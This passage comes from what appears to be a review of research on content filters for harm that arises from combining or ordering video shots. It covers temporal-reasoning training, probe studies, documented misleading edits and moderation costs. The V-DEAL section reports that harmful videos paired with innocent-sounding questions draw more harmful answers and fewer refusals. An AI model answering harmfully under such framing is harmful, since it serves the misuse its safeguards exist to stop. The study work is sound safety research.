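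The control is strong evidence that order caused the improvement, because it kept the images, answers and training schedule the same. Most of the gain came from TOMATO, a benchmark whose questions can't be answered from a single frame. Without TOMATO, the average gains were only 1.1 to 3.0 points. All three models became slightly worse on the MotionBench benchmark. Luan and colleagues chose the types of motion with these four benchmarks in mind, but the models also improved on *TimeBlind*, which played no part in the design. Qwen3.5-9B's score there rose from 25.0 to 42.7 per cent of pairs, not far below GPT-5's.

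The shuffled control also shows that training can change a model's answers without improving its judgement. On questions about speed, the original Qwen3.5-9B rarely described anything as accelerating or decelerating. After training, both the ORDO version and the control gave one of these answers about two-thirds of the time. Those answers were right 96 per cent of the time for the ORDO version and 55 per cent for the control. A filter trained on harmful montages could similarly learn to flag more of them without learning which order makes them harmful.

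Luan and colleagues then shuffled the test frames on TOMATO. The trained Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 54.6 to 25.6 per cent and the original's from 32.1 to 23.3 per cent, so nearly all of the trained model's advantage disappeared. They also reversed clips whose correct answer has an opposite, such as accelerating and decelerating. The trained model switched to the opposite answer 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.9 per cent for the original. A filter would need to switch its answer in this way when someone swaps P and W.

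Shuffling the frames in intact pairs, which preserved the movement within each pair, restored only 1.4 to 1.5 points compared with shuffling every frame separately. Most of the loss therefore came from disrupting the sequence over longer stretches. This is encouraging for edited video, where the order that matters is between shots. But the models learned about visible motion, and the experiments don't show that this helps them understand what two shots imply together.

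### Information that models hold but don't use

To find out why the original models did so badly on speed, Luan and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish acceleration from deceleration in 164 TOMATO clips. They probed the activations at the frames and at the position where the model begins its answer, then compared the probes' results with the model's own choice between the two options. Guessing would be correct about 50 per cent of the time.

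| Model | Probe on the frames, before training | Probe at the answer, last layer, after training | Model's own choice, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Molmo2-8B | at most 61% | up to 89% | 90% |

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly only 52 per cent of the time, although a probe could read the right answer from the model's activations for the frames with 84 per cent accuracy. At the answer position, the probe's accuracy fell from 83 per cent in an early layer to 60 per cent in the last. The model had computed the information but lost most of it before answering. Training made the information available where the answer is formed.

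Molmo2 seems to have had a different problem, because the probes found little information about speed anywhere in the original model. Luan and colleagues note that Molmo2 encodes every frame separately, unlike the Qwen models. Training created a signal that the probes could detect. This difference affects how to fix a model, because one that already holds the information may need only to learn when to use it.

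These percentages are uncertain by about seven points either way because there were few clips. The probes also didn't identify what the trained models rely on. When the researchers removed the parts of the activations that the probes used, the models' choices changed by at most 1.2 points, hardly more than when they removed random parts.

### Judging a single claim

A filter usually has to judge a video without seeing the other version for comparison. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, found that this makes order harder to use. They tested the same facts in three formats. An open model correctly answered which of two events came first 64 per cent of the time, and picked the true claim from two opposite ones 62 per cent of the time. When it judged each claim separately with a yes or no, it favoured the true claim only 52 per cent of the time,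 barely better than chance. In all three formats, it recognized more than 90 per cent of claims that named the wrong event.

Probes distinguished true from false orders better than the model's answers did, and the probes became much less accurate when the researchers shuffled or removed the frames. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the information was partly accessible but doesn't show that the model used it.

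They also explain why a small preference for the right order may have little practical use. They split each pair of scores into a midpoint, which reflects how plausible the model rates the events in general, and the gap between the scores for the true and false orders. The midpoints varied about twice as much from video to video as the gaps did.

A filter might score the accusing and harmless versions of one video 0.62 and 0.54, and those of another 0.35 and 0.27. The accusing version scores higher both times, but any threshold low enough to catch the second accusation also blocks the harmless version of the first video. When Choi and colleagues subtracted the midpoint of each pair of scores, their measure of how well the scores separated true from false claims rose from 0.54 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To make this correction, a platform would need to score a video in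 both orders, but an ordinary upload comes in only one. The platform could create the other order by swapping the shots itself, but that would at least double the computation, and it would have to choose which shots to swap.

Choi and colleagues tested descriptions of ordinary events, and the results might differ for claims about harm. But their yes-or-no format is closer to a filter's task than the multiple-choice questions in most other studies.

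### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

A model that understands a video may still respond to it unsafely. *Video-SafetyBench* showed that models give more unsafe answers about harmful videos when the question sounds innocent, but it did not establish whether the models had failed to recognize the harm. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *V-DEAL*, using six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 5,020 videos from three benchmarks. They gave each model eight frames per video.

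With openly harmful questions, the models gave harmful answers 35.8 per cent of the time and refused 53.1 per cent of the time. With innocent-sounding questions about the same videos, harmful answers rose to 48.3 per cent and refusals fell to 14.2 per cent. Poor recognition doesn't seem to be the main problem, because when Zhang and colleagues asked the models to label what the videos showed, average accuracy ranged from 81 to 96 per cent. The most accurate model, InternVL3.5-8B, still gave harmful answers 49.1 per cent of the time. These accuracy figures may overstate how well the models understood the videos, since a measure that gives rare labels equal weight was lower, at 77 to 87 per cent.

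Zhang and colleagues then looked for an internal signal of refusal. They averaged a model's activations separately over inputs it had refused and inputs it had not, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for refusal. The further an input's activations lie along that direction, the more the model's internal state resembles a refusal. In all six models, this signal was weaker for a harmful video with an innocent question than for a harmful question with no video.

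Harmful answers fell from 48.3 to 0.8 per cent when the models were told to summarize the visual evidence before deciding whether to answer. This supports the view that the models had recognized most of the harm. But every video in this test was harmful, and some models refused more than 95 per cent of the questions, so the result doesn't show whether they would also refuse innocent questions about harmless videos.

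The harm in these videos is visible in the footage, so the same prompt might do little for P then W. A summary such as "a man stands outside a shop, and the shop's window is broken" contains nothing to refuse. To test whether a model misses the order or misjudges the harm, researchers could ask it what a viewer would conclude from each order before asking whether the video breaks the rules. If it mentions an accusation only for P then W but still calls that video harmless, it has used the order but misjudged the harm. If it gives the same account of both versions, a stricter safety policy can't make it distinguish them.

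## Documented cases of misleading or hateful editing

Researchers made or selected the videos in these tests, but people were editing ordinary footage into harmful films long before safety filters existed. Three well-documented cases are a Nazi propaganda film, a Facebook video of President Biden and a BBC programme about Donald Trump. They differ in how much information a viewer or a filter needs to recognize the harm.

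### Rats and people in *The Eternal Jew*

*Der ewige Jude* (*The Eternal Jew*) is a Nazi film in the style of a documentary that opened in German cinemas on 28 November 1940. Fritz Hippler directed it with input from the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, it includes scenes that military propaganda crews shot in the Warsaw and Lodz ghettos.

The film's most notorious sequence compares Jews to rats that carry disease and overrun the continent. According to The History Place, a history website, the film intercuts footage of Jews suffering in the Warsaw Ghetto with scenes of rats. The harm comes from the combination of shots, as in the earlier example of the rats and the families.

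The Nazi Party's monthly magazine for propagandists made the intended meaning clear by titling its review "The Film of a 2000-Year Rat Migration", as translated in Calvin University's *A Nazi review of "The Eternal Jew"*. The reviewer also praised the film for using "genuine material taken from real life". That was only partly true, since Hippler also used posed or faked pictures, according to *Der ewige Jude*, an entry in the German film database filmportal.

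Viewers needed very little knowledge to understand the comparison, because the narrator made it explicitly. The blog post *World Rat Day* quotes him as saying that rats spread disease and that Jews infect other races in the same way. A filter that only transcribed the speech could therefore flag the film. Because the narration is hateful by itself, the sequence doesn't meet the definition of distributed implicit harm, though a silent version would be much harder for a filter to detect.

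The narrator also attacks people whose pictures show nothing he can criticize. In a passage about assimilated Jews in Berlin, transcribed in German History in Documents and Images' *The Eternal Jew*, he concedes that they look like everyone else, then presents this as the danger.

Hippler also included clips of famous people, among them Albert Einstein and the actor Peter Lorre, and treated some actors as though they were the murderers they had played. Seeing the trick depends on knowing where the footage came from, and a viewer who didn't recognize the films might mistake a performance for evidence.

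Sources disagree about how many people chose to see *The Eternal Jew*. The Holocaust Museum calls it quite popular in Germany and occupied Europe, while German History in Documents and Images reports that it was far less successful than two antisemitic feature films of the same year. But police and SS units had to watch it. The film compares Jews with rats and ends with Hitler's January 1939 speech predicting the annihilation of the Jews, so the comparison was part of an argument for killing people. Nobody can separate the effect of the rat sequence from that of the rest of the film or the propaganda around it.

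### The looped video of President Biden

In October 2022, Biden went to vote in the US midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, who was voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed one above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek.

In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second edit of a video in which President Biden places an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter. The edit repeated the moment when his hand touched her chest, so that he seemed to be molesting her. The user added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile". The case reached the Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on Meta's decisions about individual posts and non-binding policy recommendations. The Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) gives the fullest account of the case.

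This edit repeats part of a shot instead of joining different shots, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of harm. But it poses the same problem for a frame classifier, because the genuine footage contains every image in the loop. A filter that scores every frame and keeps the highest score can't rate the loop as more harmful than the original.

Another user reported the video as hate speech, and Meta's system closed the report without human review. The user appealed, and a human reviewer left the post up. The user then appealed to the Board. Better detection would have changed little, because the human reviewer found that the post broke no rule.

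Other posts with the same clip had gone viral in January 2023, and fact-checkers had rated many of them. Those ratings applied to each video together with its caption, so Meta's matching system didn't extend them to a post with a different caption. This post had fewer than 30 views.

### Meta's manipulated-media rule

Meta introduced its manipulated-media rule in 2020, mainly out of concern about realistic AI-generated video. To qualify for removal, a video had to meet three conditions:

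- Someone had used AI to make or alter it.
- It would probably mislead an average person into believing that someone had said words they hadn't said.
- An average person wouldn't notice the alteration.

The Biden clip didn't meet the first two conditions, because its maker used ordinary editing and changed what Biden seemed to do, not what he seemed to say. Most of the Board thought it didn't meet the third either, because the loop was obvious. P then W would also have failed the first two. Meta's other rules didn't cover the Biden clip, because its bullying policy allows people to accuse adults of crimes, even in contemptuous terms.

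The Board upheld Meta's decision in February 2024 but called the rule incoherent. Meta said that when it wrote the rule, it considered videos of speech the most misleading and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true. Most of the experts it consulted thought that videos altered without AI were more common and not necessarily less misleading.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, to content that shows people doing things they didn't do, and to every method of alteration. It also recommended that Meta define the harms the rule is meant to prevent, and label altered media instead of removing it unless the post breaks another rule. A minority of members wanted this post removed anyway, because it presented false evidence of a serious crime.

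Meta accepted all three recommendations in April 2024, and promised in *Altered Video of President Biden* to start labelling AI-generated content in May and to stop removing videos under the old rule in July. But the new "Made with AI" labels relied on technical markers in the file or on users saying they had used AI, and neither would identify an ordinary cut. Only a separate, more prominent label for high-risk content could apply to a video like the Biden clip.

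The current rule, in Meta's *Misinformation*, no longer requires that AI was used or that speech was faked. Meta "may" label a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, if it was digitally created or altered and is particularly likely to deceive the public about a matter of public importance. This could cover the Biden clip, but it is doubtful that it covers P then W. An accusation against an unknown man might not be a matter of public importance. It is also unclear whether placing two untouched shots in a misleading order counts as "altered", especially as Meta gives shortening a video for artistic reasons as an example of a harmless edit.

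Meta also rarely applies the label. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* concerns a video posted in March 2025, after the arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Someone added chants of "Duterte" and the on-screen word "Netherland" to footage of a protest in Serbia, so that it looked like a rally for him near the court where he faced charges. The original post had about 100,000 views.

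In this case, the automated system did flag the post as possible misinformation. Meta sent it to fact-checkers and temporarily showed it to fewer people outside the United States. The fact-checkers never reached the post because they had too many others to review. They had already rated similar videos false, but this version had an extra song on the soundtrack, so the matching system didn't treat it as a copy. The post also didn't get the high-risk label, because only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it and nobody had referred the post to them. The Board decided that the post should have had that label.

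When Meta chooses posts for fact-checkers, it also considers user reports and comments that express disbelief, so the system may have been responding to viewers who recognized the footage. The case therefore does not show that Meta's classifier interpreted the edit correctly.

A later decision, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, found much the same problem with a fabricated video of war damage. Meta's systems could automatically add the basic AI label only to still images, so a video got the label only if its uploader disclosed the use of AI or staff reviewed it. The Board asked Meta to use its high-risk labels much more often.

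### Trump's speech on *Panorama*

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC's current-affairs series *Panorama* broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, made by an outside production company. It included a 12-second clip of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given before his supporters stormed the US Capitol. In the clip, he tells the crowd that they are going to walk to the Capitol and continues, "I'll be there with you. And we fight. We fight like hell".

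Trump made the two remarks in the clip about 55 minutes apart. Turley (2026) quotes both passages in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*. In the first, Trump said that the crowd would walk to the Capitol to "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women". In the second, the line about fighting came after a complaint that something had gone wrong with the election. The clip also left out his remark that the crowd would march "peacefully and patriotically".

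The false impression came from joining the two passages without any sign of the gap between them. The harm didn't depend on their order, because they appeared in their original order and putting the fighting first would still have linked it to the march.

The programme also seems to contain a real example of order-dependent harm. After the speech, it showed men with American flags, as if they were answering Trump's call. The crew had filmed them before he started speaking, according to Mediaite's *Bombshell UK Report Reveals BBC ‘Doctored’ Trump Footage*, which summarizes the *Daily Telegraph*'s coverage. The scene has the same structure as P then W. If the men had appeared first, they couldn't have seemed to be responding to the speech.

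Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee, criticized both edits in a memo that leaked in November 2025. The committee had already discussed the speech edit in January and May 2025, according to BBC News' *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*. The news department had argued that the edit conveyed how Trump's supporters understood him. The standards committee took no formal action, partly because few viewers had commented on the programme. More than 500 people complained after the leak.

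The BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November 2025. The next day, the chair, Samir Shah, apologized for an "error of judgement" and accepted that the edit had given the impression of a direct call for violence. In a formal retraction that week, the BBC said it had created this impression unintentionally and had no plans to show the programme again. It denied that Trump had grounds for a defamation claim, arguing in part that the programme hadn't aired in the United States, according to Press Gazette's *BBC apologises but doesn't offer compensation to Trump over Panorama edit*.

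Not everyone thought the edit misrepresented the speech as a whole. Prospect's *Was the BBC's Trump edit actually OK* points out that the missing section included unsubstantiated claims of fraud and calls for the vice president to subvert the count. On this view, the clip was a fair summary of a speech that helped cause a riot. Even if that is right, viewers thought they were hearing a continuous statement, so they couldn't tell that the programme-makers had supplied the link between marching and fighting.

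Prescott's memo has a similar flaw. Ball's *The error at the heart of Trump's BBC attack* shows that the memo quotes two separate remarks by Trump as if one directly followed the other, with no ellipsis, so readers would have needed the transcript to notice the gap.

Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in December 2025, alleging defamation and unfair trade practices. On 10 November 2026, a federal judge in Florida, Jeffrey Kuntz, dismissed the trade-practices claim but let the defamation claim proceed. ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) notes that he didn't rule on its merits. To win, Trump, as a public figure, must prove that the BBC knew the clip was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but at this stage he only had to allege this plausibly. Another judge had ordered Trump to give evidence under oath by 11 December, a deadline the court could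 still extend.

### Harm that requires knowledge of the original

Viewers can recognize some of the harm in these cases from the video alone, but some of it only if they know about the original footage or events.

| Edit | What the video alone can reveal | What requires outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rats and people in *The Eternal Jew* | The comparison, which is hateful whatever the source of the shots | Where and how the crews filmed the people |
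| Loop of Biden and his granddaughter | The accusation, and the fact that someone altered the clip | He was placing a sticker where she asked |
| Joined passages of Trump's speech | An apparent call for violence | The passages were about 55 minutes apart |
| Men with flags after the speech | An apparent response to Trump | The crew filmed them before he spoke |

A filter could in principle detect everything in the middle column. That would be enough in the rat case, because comparing people to vermin is hateful even if every shot is authentic. In the other three cases, the harm depends on a false claim about what happened.

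Better analysis of the upload cannot fully solve that problem. Suppose Trump had said the two passages together in a different speech, and a news programme had broadcast a recording. That clip could look and sound almost exactly like *Panorama*'s. A filter must classify identical videos the same way, but only *Panorama*'s would be misleading.

A careless edit may leave traces, such as a jump in the picture or a change in background noise. These can reveal a cut but not what the editor removed. News programmes routinely shorten speeches, so a filter that flagged every cut would wrongly flag most political reporting. The Biden loop was easy to spot because it repeated, but viewers still couldn't tell from it that he had been holding a sticker.

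A filter can use information from outside the upload. Trump's full speech is available online, and a large multimodal model may well have been trained on the transcript, so it might detect that the two passages weren't spoken together. This would work best for famous people and widely recorded events. It wouldn't help with P then W if the only other recording was on the uploader's phone. At best, a filter could flag the accusation for a person to investigate.

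### How many edits go unnoticed

Case reports can't show how common misleading or hateful edits are. A case becomes known only when someone notices the edit, can prove it and has a reason to publicize it. If journalists have found 20 misleading edits, there could be 30 in total or 30,000. The social-media videos that Wang and colleagues picked by hand can't show how common these edits are either.

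The *Panorama* case suggests that people can easily miss an edit even when the original is public, since the programme drew little comment from viewers for a year. *Newsnight*, another BBC programme, had broadcast a similar edit in 2022, which the *Daily Telegraph* exposed only in November 2025, according to the Daily Sun. But some viewers may have noticed the cut and not complained because they considered it fair, and many of the later complaints probably came from people who had only read about it.

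Known cases also overrepresent presidents, broadcasters and governments. Many cameras filmed Biden voting, so fact-checkers could find the original footage. A man falsely accused of breaking a shop window has no press office to dispute the video, and there may be no other footage of the street. If the video spread only among his neighbours, it might seriously harm him without ever being documented.

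To estimate how common these edits are, researchers would need to randomly sample uploads and trace their footage to its source. This would be slow and often impossible, since many videos have no public original. Counting the videos that a filter flags would be much easier, but would leave out the ones it misses.

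## Attempts to make filters detect harm across shots

The cheapest repair is to change a model's instructions and leave the model itself alone. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that splits the judgement into three steps. For the running example, a good answer would go roughly like this:

1. Name the parts: a man stands outside a shop, and a shop window is broken.
2. Relate them: the window comes straight after the man, so viewers may think he broke it.
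3. Judge the whole: the video accuses him of a crime.

The prompt helped all four models tested: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The weaker models improved more than the stronger ones, but all four still performed much worse than models the team trained for the task.

The gain fits Wang and colleagues' view that models have difficulty relating the parts. But the second step, unlike an ordinary moderation prompt, also tells the model that there is a connection to look for. A model that looks for connections in every upload will probably find some in harmless videos too.

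Li and colleagues tried a two-round prompt on the real short videos they had collected for *Beyond the Explicit*. Their system gives Qwen3-VL-8B a transcript, 60 evenly spaced frames, and written descriptions of the speaker's tone and the background sounds. In the first round, the model picks a likely category of harm. In the second, it receives detailed rules and examples for that category and decides again.

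The model correctly identified 73 of the 172 videos that promote harmful values by implication, up from 27. It wrongly put 19 other videos in that category, up from 16. The F1 score for these videos rose from 25.1 to 55.3 per cent, but the second round explains only a small part of that gain, because a version that received the same material in a single round reached 49.6. A version with both rounds but no descriptions of tone or sound reached 48.9, so something the two versions share, perhaps the examples in the prompt, seems to account for most of the gain. The full system still missed 99 of the 172 videos. Some of these videos may also contain a part that is harmful alone, so harm that depends entirely on editing could be harder to detect.

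### Training on explained examples

Wang and colleagues got much larger gains by training. They trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each in two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the written explanations that came with the synthetic videos.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers about the same video, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The reward has four parts:

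reward = 0.5 × reasoning + 0.3 × verdict + 0.15 × category + 0.05 × format

Another language model scores the reasoning. Suppose the model being trained writes four answers about P then W, and each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1. The first answer explains the accusation correctly and gets a total of 1. The second flags the video as vandalism. Its verdict and format are right, but its category is wrong and its reasoning gets perhaps 0.2, for a total of 0.45. The other two call the video harmless and get only 0.05 each, for format. The average is about 0.39, so training strongly encourages the first answer and slightly encourages the second.

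The second stage helped the largest models a lot but hardly helped the smallest. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because a small model may label the video harmless all four times. Every answer then gets a reward of 0.05, so none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from.

Detection rose by more than 60 percentage points on the strongest models, with no loss of accuracy on harmless videos. The first stage alone brought the models close to the best untrained ones. If that comparison uses the best score without a written policy, about 21 per cent, reinforcement learning must have produced most of the gain.

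A 60-point jump is far more than any prompt achieved, and it shows that the task isn't beyond models of this size. But it probably overstates how much better they became at understanding edited video, because the same chain of AI agents made the training and test videos. A model could therefore learn patterns specific to that chain, such as the kinds of story it produces for each category. The test also gave credit only when the reasoning was right, and training taught the models to write the kind of explanation that earned credit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better explanations of videos that the models would have flagged anyway.

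The real videos are a better test because the agents didn't make them. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model detected 22 of the 128 real videos in which harm was spread across shots. Wang and colleagues report that detection "rises sharply" after training and that accuracy on harmless real videos held up. So what the models learned carries over to videos people post.

The training doesn't teach a model which order is harmful, though. The harmful and harmless examples contain different stories, so a model could learn to flag any video that shows both a man from a minority group and a broken window, in any order. Adding a relabelled copy of each harmful video with its shots swapped would prevent this. Luan and colleagues' training on motion applied the same principle and did make models use order, but nobody seems to have tried it on harmful montage.

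### Linking people and objects across frames

*VSG-Safe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the filter to turn a video into a scene graph, a network of the people and objects in it, their attributes, and the relations between them. In the paper's main example, a camera moves from a person holding a knife, to the knife, to a second person. No frame contains both people, so a classifier that checks each frame separately can't connect them.

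VSG-Safe works in stages:

1. It outlines each person and object and gives each one an identity number that stays the same when they leave the picture and return.
2. A vision-language model describes the attributes of each, such as "bloody" or "metal".
3. Another component predicts relations, including relations between things that never share a frame. "Person 1 holds knife" and "knife points toward person 2" together give "person 1 threatens person 2".
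4. Each new frame updates the graph and adds to it, so earlier information isn't lost.
5. A small neural network classifies the finished graph. One channel examines attributes and the other relations, and a learned weight decides how much each counts.

The researchers compared it with seven existing filters on 340 AI-generated videos, half of them harmless. The videos fell into three groups. In the first, a single frame showed everything relevant. In the second, the harm unfolded over a continuous take. In the third, unrelated frames interrupted the harmful material and made up about 15 per cent of the video. The table gives detection rates for four of the filters.

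| Filter | Visible in one frame | Continuous take | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHSC, an image classifier | 87.0% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Tencent's commercial filter | 81.1% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen-VL, a multimodal model | 97.3% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| VSG-Safe | 100% | 97.4% | 94.4% |

The image classifier's collapse is expected from its design. Qwen-VL's results show that a general multimodal model can already detect much of this harm, but that irrelevant footage makes it worse at this. Inserting unrelated frames at regular intervals barely affected VSG-Safe, whose accuracy stayed between 93.8 and 95.0 per cent. VSG-Safe clearly relies on the relations in its graph, since removing them cut accuracy by 36 points, compared with 17 for removing attributes.

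VSG-Safe's F1 score fell from 97.6 per cent on the team's own videos to 78.5 per cent on UGVD, an earlier collection made by other people. It still beat every other filter tested on UGVD, whose clips average only 16 frames and are often blurred, which may account for some of the drop. VSG-Safe was 94.6 per cent accurate on 3,007 further videos containing people, objects, attributes or relations missing from the original set, but the team had made those videos in the same way as the first set.

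Zhang and colleagues also gave scene graphs to existing models as extra text. On 42 difficult videos, Qwen-VL's correct answers rose from 18 to 40. The team had picked videos on which the models did badly, so some improvement was likely whatever they changed. The new prompt also listed specific things to look for, such as someone pointing a weapon at a person. The team didn't test the list without the graph, so it is hard to know how much the graph contributed.

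VSG-Safe only partly addresses harm that is absent from every frame. It checks for sexual content, violence, threats, self-harm and illegal activity, and many of its test videos show these openly. Even in the knife example, the threat is an event in the scene, which the filter has to piece together from partial views. The accusation in P then W is not in the scene, so a correct graph would record a man standing outside a shop and a broken window, with no relation between them. A correct graph would also show no relation between the rats and the families.

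The filter also might not respond to the order of the shots. It uses frame order when it infers relations, but its graph accumulates what it finds, so the final graph could contain the same man and the same window whichever came first. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with the shots swapped.

A scene graph might still be a useful first step. A second model could use it to predict which relations a viewer would add. When W follows P, the viewer adds the relation "man broke window". A system that listed such additions separately from what the footage shows would at least make the accusation explicit.

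### False alarms among a million uploads

A filter that does well on a balanced test can still be nearly useless on a platform where this kind of harm is rare. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a written policy, detected 35.2 per cent of the videos whose harm was spread across shots, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. This was the best result on real videos from a model without special training.

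Suppose that 100 of every million uploads carry this kind of harm. The calculation is short:

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.352 ≈ 35
- Missed videos: 100 − 35 = 65
- Wrong flags: 999,900 × 0.016 ≈ 16,000

Only about 1 flag in 450 would be right. Better detection alone helps little. If a filter caught 80 of the 100 with the same false-alarm rate, still only about 1 flag in 200 would be right.

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, because nobody has measured how common these videos are. The table shows how the share of flags that are correct changes with that figure if the detection rate stays at 35.2 per cent.

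| Harmful videos per million | False-alarm rate of 1.6% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% of flags correct | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 78% |

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on two mistakes on 122 harmless videos. The true rate on videos like those could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.8 per cent, or between 2,000 and 58,000 wrong flags per million harmless videos.

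There is also good reason to think 16,000 is too high. Wang and colleagues made the test difficult by choosing harmless videos on the same topics as the harmful ones. Most uploads are on unrelated topics, such as cake recipes, and a filter is unlikely to flag those for a hidden accusation. Its false-alarm rate across all uploads could therefore be far lower than in the test.

For half of its flags to be right at the assumed prevalence, the filter would need a much lower false-positive rate, at most about 35 per million harmless videos. To show with reasonable confidence that a filter is that accurate, researchers would need to run it on roughly 85,000 randomly chosen harmless uploads and find no false positives. Existing test sets of this kind have only a few hundred or a few thousand harmless videos, which were not chosen to represent ordinary uploads.

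### Satire, news and victims' own videos

A filter that looks for implied meaning will raise most of its false alarms on videos that imply something, including satire, news reports and documentaries. A satirist who cuts from a cabinet meeting to pigs at a trough uses the same technique as someone who cuts from refugees to rats. A history programme may show the rat sequence from *The Eternal Jew* to explain how it worked.

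Even P then W has an innocent use. The man might own the shop and post the video to show what someone did to his window. The shots and their order would be the same, but the video would report an attack on a member of a minority group. A filter trained to find accusations against minorities could easily mistake it for one and might remove it.

People also differ in what they take a video to imply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that whether a combination of shots is harmful may depend on its social and cultural context, and leave this to future work. In Li and colleagues' study, the three labels given to each video agreed closely even for implied harm, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But all the labels came from a team of ten who had helped define the categories and had trained together in three rounds. Their agreement shows that people can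 apply a shared standard consistently, but not that viewers in another country, or the people who posted the videos, would accept that standard.

This matters more for implied harm than for open violence. Li and colleagues' category covers content that promotes "harmful, distorted, or inappropriate social values", and they defined it partly from government rules and platform policies. A filter built on such a category could suppress criticism that a government or platform dislikes. Zhang and colleagues raise a related worry that automated filters for sexual content may contribute to over-censorship, stigma and lost income for people who make such material legally.

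The usual proposal, having a person check each flag before anything happens to the video, would help, but harmful videos are so rare that most of those the reviewer confirmed would still be harmless. Zhang and colleagues say that reducing these risks requires both human involvement and rules for how platforms use the filter. In Wang and colleagues' study, people called 93.75 per cent of the harmful real videos harmful, along with 6.25 per cent of the harmless ones. A reviewer with those error rates who checked the 16,035 flags from the example above would confirm 33 harmful videos and about 1,000 harmless ones.

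Trained moderators with a written policy should do better than volunteers answering a one-line question. Requiring two reviewers to agree would cut the wrong removals to about 60 if their mistakes were independent, but an ambiguous video that misleads one reviewer would probably mislead the next. Li and colleagues call human review essential for implied harm, but also costly, subjective and weak on subtle cases.

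Reviewers would work faster and more accurately if the filter stated its reasons. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe a moderation model that captions each video, focusing on details relevant to the platform's policies, so that a person can check the basis for a decision. For edited video, the most useful explanation would name the shots, the inference viewers are likely to draw, and the rule that inference would break. If the explanation read "the video implies that the man in the first shot broke the window in the second", both the reviewer and an uploader who wants to appeal would know what to check.

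A filter's fluent explanation can persuade a tired reviewer to see an accusation that few viewers would have noticed. Platforms could guard against this by having some reviewers watch the video and write down what it implies before they read the explanation.

Labeling videos instead of removing them would make mistakes less harmful. A note that two clips come from different days leaves the video up and gives viewers what they need to judge it. This suits false implications like the *Panorama* edit, where the missing information is a fact that someone can look up. It does little about the comparison of people to rats, which doesn't mislead anyone about where the footage came from. Viewers would also soon learn to ignore warnings if they saw 16,000 unnecessary ones per million uploads.

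### What it costs to check every upload

*Filter-And-Refine*, which describes TikTok's moderation system, calls running a large multimodal model on all traffic "prohibitively expensive" for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of videos a day. Recent figures suggest that the cost depends heavily on the model and on how much of each video it is given.

*What Does the Model See?* (2026) measured the cost of analysing news videos with Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model. Using frames and sound, the model took 1.11 seconds per video on one A100 graphics processor, or $1.06 per thousand videos at Amazon's prices. Analysing 100 million uploads a day would require nearly 1,300 processors running continuously and cost about $106,000 a day, which a large company could afford. Having the model describe each video before answering raised the cost to $1.35 per thousand.

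Buying access to a stronger model costs more. *Efficient Omni-modal Large Language Model Inference via Per-Query Modality Selection* (2026) gives a list price of $1.40 per million video tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. If each frame takes 256 tokens, as in one of the open models that Chen and colleagues describe, eight frames cost about 0.3 cents. A one-minute video at two frames per second costs 4.3 cents, or $4.3 million a day for 100 million such videos, not counting sound or the model's answer. Sampling densely enough to include every short shot therefore accounts for much of the cost.

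Reasoning also makes moderation slower. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) timed models on posts with still images. A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering took nearly four seconds for a post with four images, while the version without reasoning took less than half a second. Longer instructions can also raise costs. Giving a Gemini 3.5 model the fullest version of the policy raised the cost of the test from $26.21 to $40.68. Step-by-step reasoning and a written policy helped untrained models most with distributed implicit harm, so running a model without them saves time and money but is likely to be the least effective option.

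Methods that reduce the cost of ordinary moderation may miss harm that arises across shots. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that models classified videos best when they used pictures and sound as well as text, but at a much higher cost than text alone. A platform that reads only transcripts to save money will miss a silent montage. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, suggests that cheaper models can handle most routine traffic and that the most capable ones may be too slow and expensive for real-time use. But P then W looks like routine traffic, so it would probably go to a cheaper model.

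TikTok's cascade has the same difficulty. Its first stage compares uploads with a bank of known risky videos and drops 97.5 per cent of them, which cuts computation to 1.5 per cent of what full coverage would take. Adding P then W to the bank might not help much, because the first stage would probably also pick out thousands of ordinary videos of people outside shops.

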